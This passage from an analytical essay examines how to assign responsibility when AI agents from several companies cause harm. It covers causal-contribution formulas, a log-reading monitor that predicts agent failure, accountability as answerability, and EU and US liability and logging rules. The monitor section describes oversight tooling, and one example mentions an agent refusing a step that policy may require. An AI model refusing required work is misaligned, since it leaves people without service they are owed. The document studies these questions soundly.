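If either mistake alone would have misdirected the money, each company's contribution is zero and the institutions bear all the responsibility. Non-evasion doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out ignoring contributions above zero. Two careless companies would escape responsibility because each could blame the other, which is the outcome Hu and colleagues set out to prevent. Shapley values would assign each company half in both situations, but computing them takes many more replays.

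The result also depends on how a party is neutralised. If the replay removes the model, no payment occurs, so the model's developer has a contribution of 1. If the replay substitutes a rival model that makes the same mistake, the developer's contribution is 0. Hu and colleagues specify that the replay should preserve each party's role, which favours substitution, but somebody still has to choose the substitute.

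They then divide responsibility along eight dimensions, including law, ethics, standards and professionalism, with weights that depend on the setting. Suppose only standards and regulation count, and the operator scores 0.6 on standards and 0.2 on regulation. Its share is 0.4 with equal weights, and 0.52 if standards has a weight of 0.8 and regulation 0.2. But the first condition ties the ratio between shares to causal contributions. The two calculations can produce different shares, and the definitions don't rank one above the other.

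### Predicting failure from a partial run

Hu and colleagues support the proposal with a monitor that reads an agent's log during a run and estimates the risk of failure. Software converts each step into a standard record of what the agent saw, what it did and what came back. It then reduces each record to a symbol from a learned alphabet of events, and a trained model scores the sequence of symbols so far. One version of the monitor is a finite automaton, a small diagram of states that a human auditor can read.

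During training, a partial run counted as a warning case if the run later failed and fewer than a set number of steps remained. The team tested the monitors on four benchmarks, whose tasks include web browsing, customer service and command-line work. The trained monitors ranked partial runs by risk well above chance, and did much better than a language model without special training.

Such a monitor could stop a run before it does damage, but it doesn't measure any party's contribution, because it doesn't estimate how likely the failure would have been without that party's decisions. One of the automaton's warning states is an error message such as "out of stock", with a risk score of 0.548. The message predicts failure, but deleting it would not put the item back in stock. In the customer-service runs, another warning state covers an agent refusing to add insurance after a booking, which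 the company's policy may require.

The training labels also record whether a task failed, not whether anyone was harmed. The household's payment went through, so a checker that tested only whether the assistant had paid the bill would have counted the task as a success.

The paper's example of assigning responsibility comes from WebArena, a benchmark of web-navigation tasks. One warning state is a poorly aimed search query, which occurs on average a quarter of the way through the run and has a risk score of 0.510. In another, the agent leaves the site to search Google, on average 40% of the way through, with a score of 0.434. Hu and colleagues hold the developer of the agent's search skill responsible for the query, for not specifying where the skill should search. They hold the platform's operator responsible for the detour, for not restricting navigation. They also assign some responsibility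 to the agent's developer for not testing the components together, almost none to the user, and the rest to institutions.

The assignments of responsibility include no numerical shares, and nobody reran the tasks with a better skill or tighter restrictions. They are therefore judgements about who should have prevented what. The skill's developer could reply that the model chose the query, and the warning state would fit that account equally well.

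### Cost and conflicting values

Requiring provenance from everyone in the chain could favour large companies and delay useful systems. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust is the real limit on deployment, citing research on self-driving cars, where they see public trust as a bigger obstacle than technical ability. This is only partly convincing. Their paper also cites a survey in which 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents, so distrust is hardly stopping deployment. Their reply also doesn't address the burden on small companies, which could be heavy. One of the paper's conditions for deployment is testing every combination of components that might run together, and twenty skills that can all run together form more than a million combinations.

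Another objection is that parties with different interests and values will never agree on the weights. Hu and colleagues answer that the weights at least make the disagreement visible, so people can contest it. That is an advantage if a sector sets the weights before an incident, as the paper recommends. After an incident, each company would know which weights reduced its share and argue for those.

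### Accountability as answering to someone

Many scholars treat accountability as a relationship. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several fields use the word, and cites a review that found 113 conceptions in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. In most conceptions, one party owes an account of its conduct and another has the right to demand it.

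The process has three phases. The household would ask why its money went to a stranger, and the operator would describe what happened. The household could then ask why the consolidation step had dropped the web page's address, and the operator could defend the design. Finally, the household, an ombudsman or a court would judge the operator's conduct and choose a remedy. The operator might have to pay the real supplier, compensate the household for its other losses, accept a penalty, or change its software to prevent the same error.

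Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with robots delivering aid after an earthquake. Supplies arrive hours late, and the human operator asks the delivery robot why. It had made a detour to let a rescue robot work, and had then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. It hadn't requested a new map because a rule allowed this only if the current one was at least a day old. The operator sends the supplies by drone, lowers the minimum age to an hour, and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. When some of those drones fail days later, the operator's supervisor demands an explanation, and requires operators to consult a technician before reducing maintenance again. The operator and supervisor use these conversations to correct several faults without calculating anyone's share of the responsibility.

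This view can also consider whether a party took enough care, which Hu and colleagues' formula omits. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city that builds its storm drains for a flood expected once in 20 years. If a once-in-a-century flood arrives, the formula would assign the city a share of responsibility, because the city could have foreseen the flood and bigger drains would have reduced the damage. But the city can argue that its drains met the best practice of the time, and a reasonable judge might accept that.

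But an account can be persuasive without being true, so a relationship of this kind still needs evidence. Cranefield and Oren contrast the speeches officials in ancient Athens gave to defend their conduct with the work of auditors, who checked the books against clear standards. They recommend recording the relevant state of the world at each of an agent's decisions, the options considered, the reasons for the choice and the results. They acknowledge that nobody can prove in advance which details will matter, so organisations may have to set rules for what to record.

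They also want software agents themselves to account for their actions and to demand that others do the same. The household's assistant could answer questions and accept a new rule about bank details, though its explanation might omit what influenced it. It has no money to compensate the household, so a person or an organisation still has to be responsible for what it does.

### Fixing responsibility by rule

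Organisations often decide who is accountable before anything happens. Cranefield and Oren describe the RACI matrix, a common management chart in which several people can be responsible for doing a task but exactly one is accountable for it, so people can identify who is accountable without replaying the events.

A legal rule could likewise make the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use, liable for the agent's actions. The household would then need to prove only that the deployer's agent caused a loss by sending the money to the wrong account. The deployer could insure against such claims and would have a reason to demand good records from its suppliers. Even Hu and colleagues accept that their framework can identify the parties without full provenance.

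The drawback is that a small company could have to pay for a fault in memory software that it could not inspect. The software's supplier would also have little incentive to fix the fault unless the company could recover the money from it. Such a rule compensates the victim quickly, but the companies still need evidence to divide the cost afterwards.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.

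The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes a similar duty on providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent's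 accumulated memories could greatly change its behaviour, but would probably not count as a change in its design.

An ordinary bill-paying assistant probably isn't high-risk, and even when the duties apply, they will fit agents with memory poorly. Article 12 doesn't mention memory writes or the links between them, and it specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If an agent stored a wrong number in March and first used it in November, a company that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the log entry from March. The company might have breached the requirement to choose a suitable period, but the household would still not have the entry.

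### Compensation under EU law

The EU planned a separate law for people harmed by AI, the AI Liability Directive. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under some conditions, presume that the AI had caused the damage. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, but Hu and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still discuss the directive's presumption of causation as if it were available.

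The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), contains some of the same tools. It explicitly includes software and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products, so courts may have to decide when an updated assistant counts as a new product.

The new directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. A payment to the wrong account probably causes none of these kinds of damage, so the household would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. But if the unpaid supplier stopped delivering oil, the heating failed, and frozen pipes burst and flooded the house, the household could claim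 for the damage to its home if it could show that a defect in the assistant had caused it.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release, which seems to cover an assistant that changes as it stores memories. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in, such as the memory software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the household can also claim from an importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

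If the household presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order has to be proportionate and respect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence were a log of thousands of entries. The company can also ask for the household's evidence, such as its messages to the assistant.

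The household normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the household may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

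Several companies can be jointly and severally liable, so the household can claim the whole amount from any one of them. A fraudster's involvement doesn't reduce what a company owes, though the household's own fault can reduce it. The company that pays can then seek money from the others under national law. Shares like those in Hu and colleagues' formula would therefore matter mainly in disputes between the companies. However, a manufacturer can't recover money from a small software supplier if the manufacturer has waived that right by contract.

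### Who can be sued in the United States

In the United States, the most direct rule so far is California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan argues in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the law works for a single agent but not for a chain of agents from different companies, because it does not determine how those companies should divide the loss.

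Older doctrines don't fit such chains well either. The rules on component parts assume a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas a coordinating agent may choose another company's agent mid-task. Respondeat superior, under which employers answer for their employees, depends on finding a principal who authorised the action, but perhaps no human chose that combination of agents. A plaintiff could instead sue the companies as joint wrongdoers, but the court would need evidence of what each one contributed.

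Srinivasan therefore recommends a legal duty to log every handoff between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. She also suggests that lawmakers could create a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. A plaintiff could then proceed without a complete record, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep one.

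### What a missing record does to each side's case

The table applies these rules to the household whose home flooded. It assumes that the new directive covers the assistant, except where the table mentions the United States.

| Missing record | The household's case | The companies' case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has the log but won't disclose it | Stronger, because the court presumes a defect | The operator has to rebut the presumption without its best evidence |
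| The log never existed, or the operator deleted it | Weaker, unless the household can show that a defect is likely | The operator can't show that its software worked properly |
| Nobody logged the handoffs between companies | In the EU, one liable company can still owe the full amount. In the US, the claim may fail for lack of proof | The company that pays may be unable to recover from the others |
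| The household's approvals and instructions are gone | The household can't show the limits it set | The operator can't show that the household was at fault |

The first two rows show a weakness in the directive. A company that kept a damaging record and withheld it could be in a worse position than one that recorded nothing, because the duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which does not include a log that never existed. The rule for cases of excessive difficulty narrows this gap, but the household still has to persuade the court that a defect or a causal link is likely.

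Different time limits widen the gap. Under the directive, the household has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A company could therefore lawfully delete a log and face a claim two years later, when neither side could reconstruct what the assistant did.

An operator that keeps few records still takes a risk, because a log would be its best defence if the memory supplier was at fault or the household had confirmed the wrong number itself. But an operator that expects its own software to be at fault has less reason to keep one. A logging duty could change that if courts treated a breach as grounds for presuming a defect. The directive allows this when the rule is a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Courts have yet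 to decide whether the AI Act's logging rules qualify.
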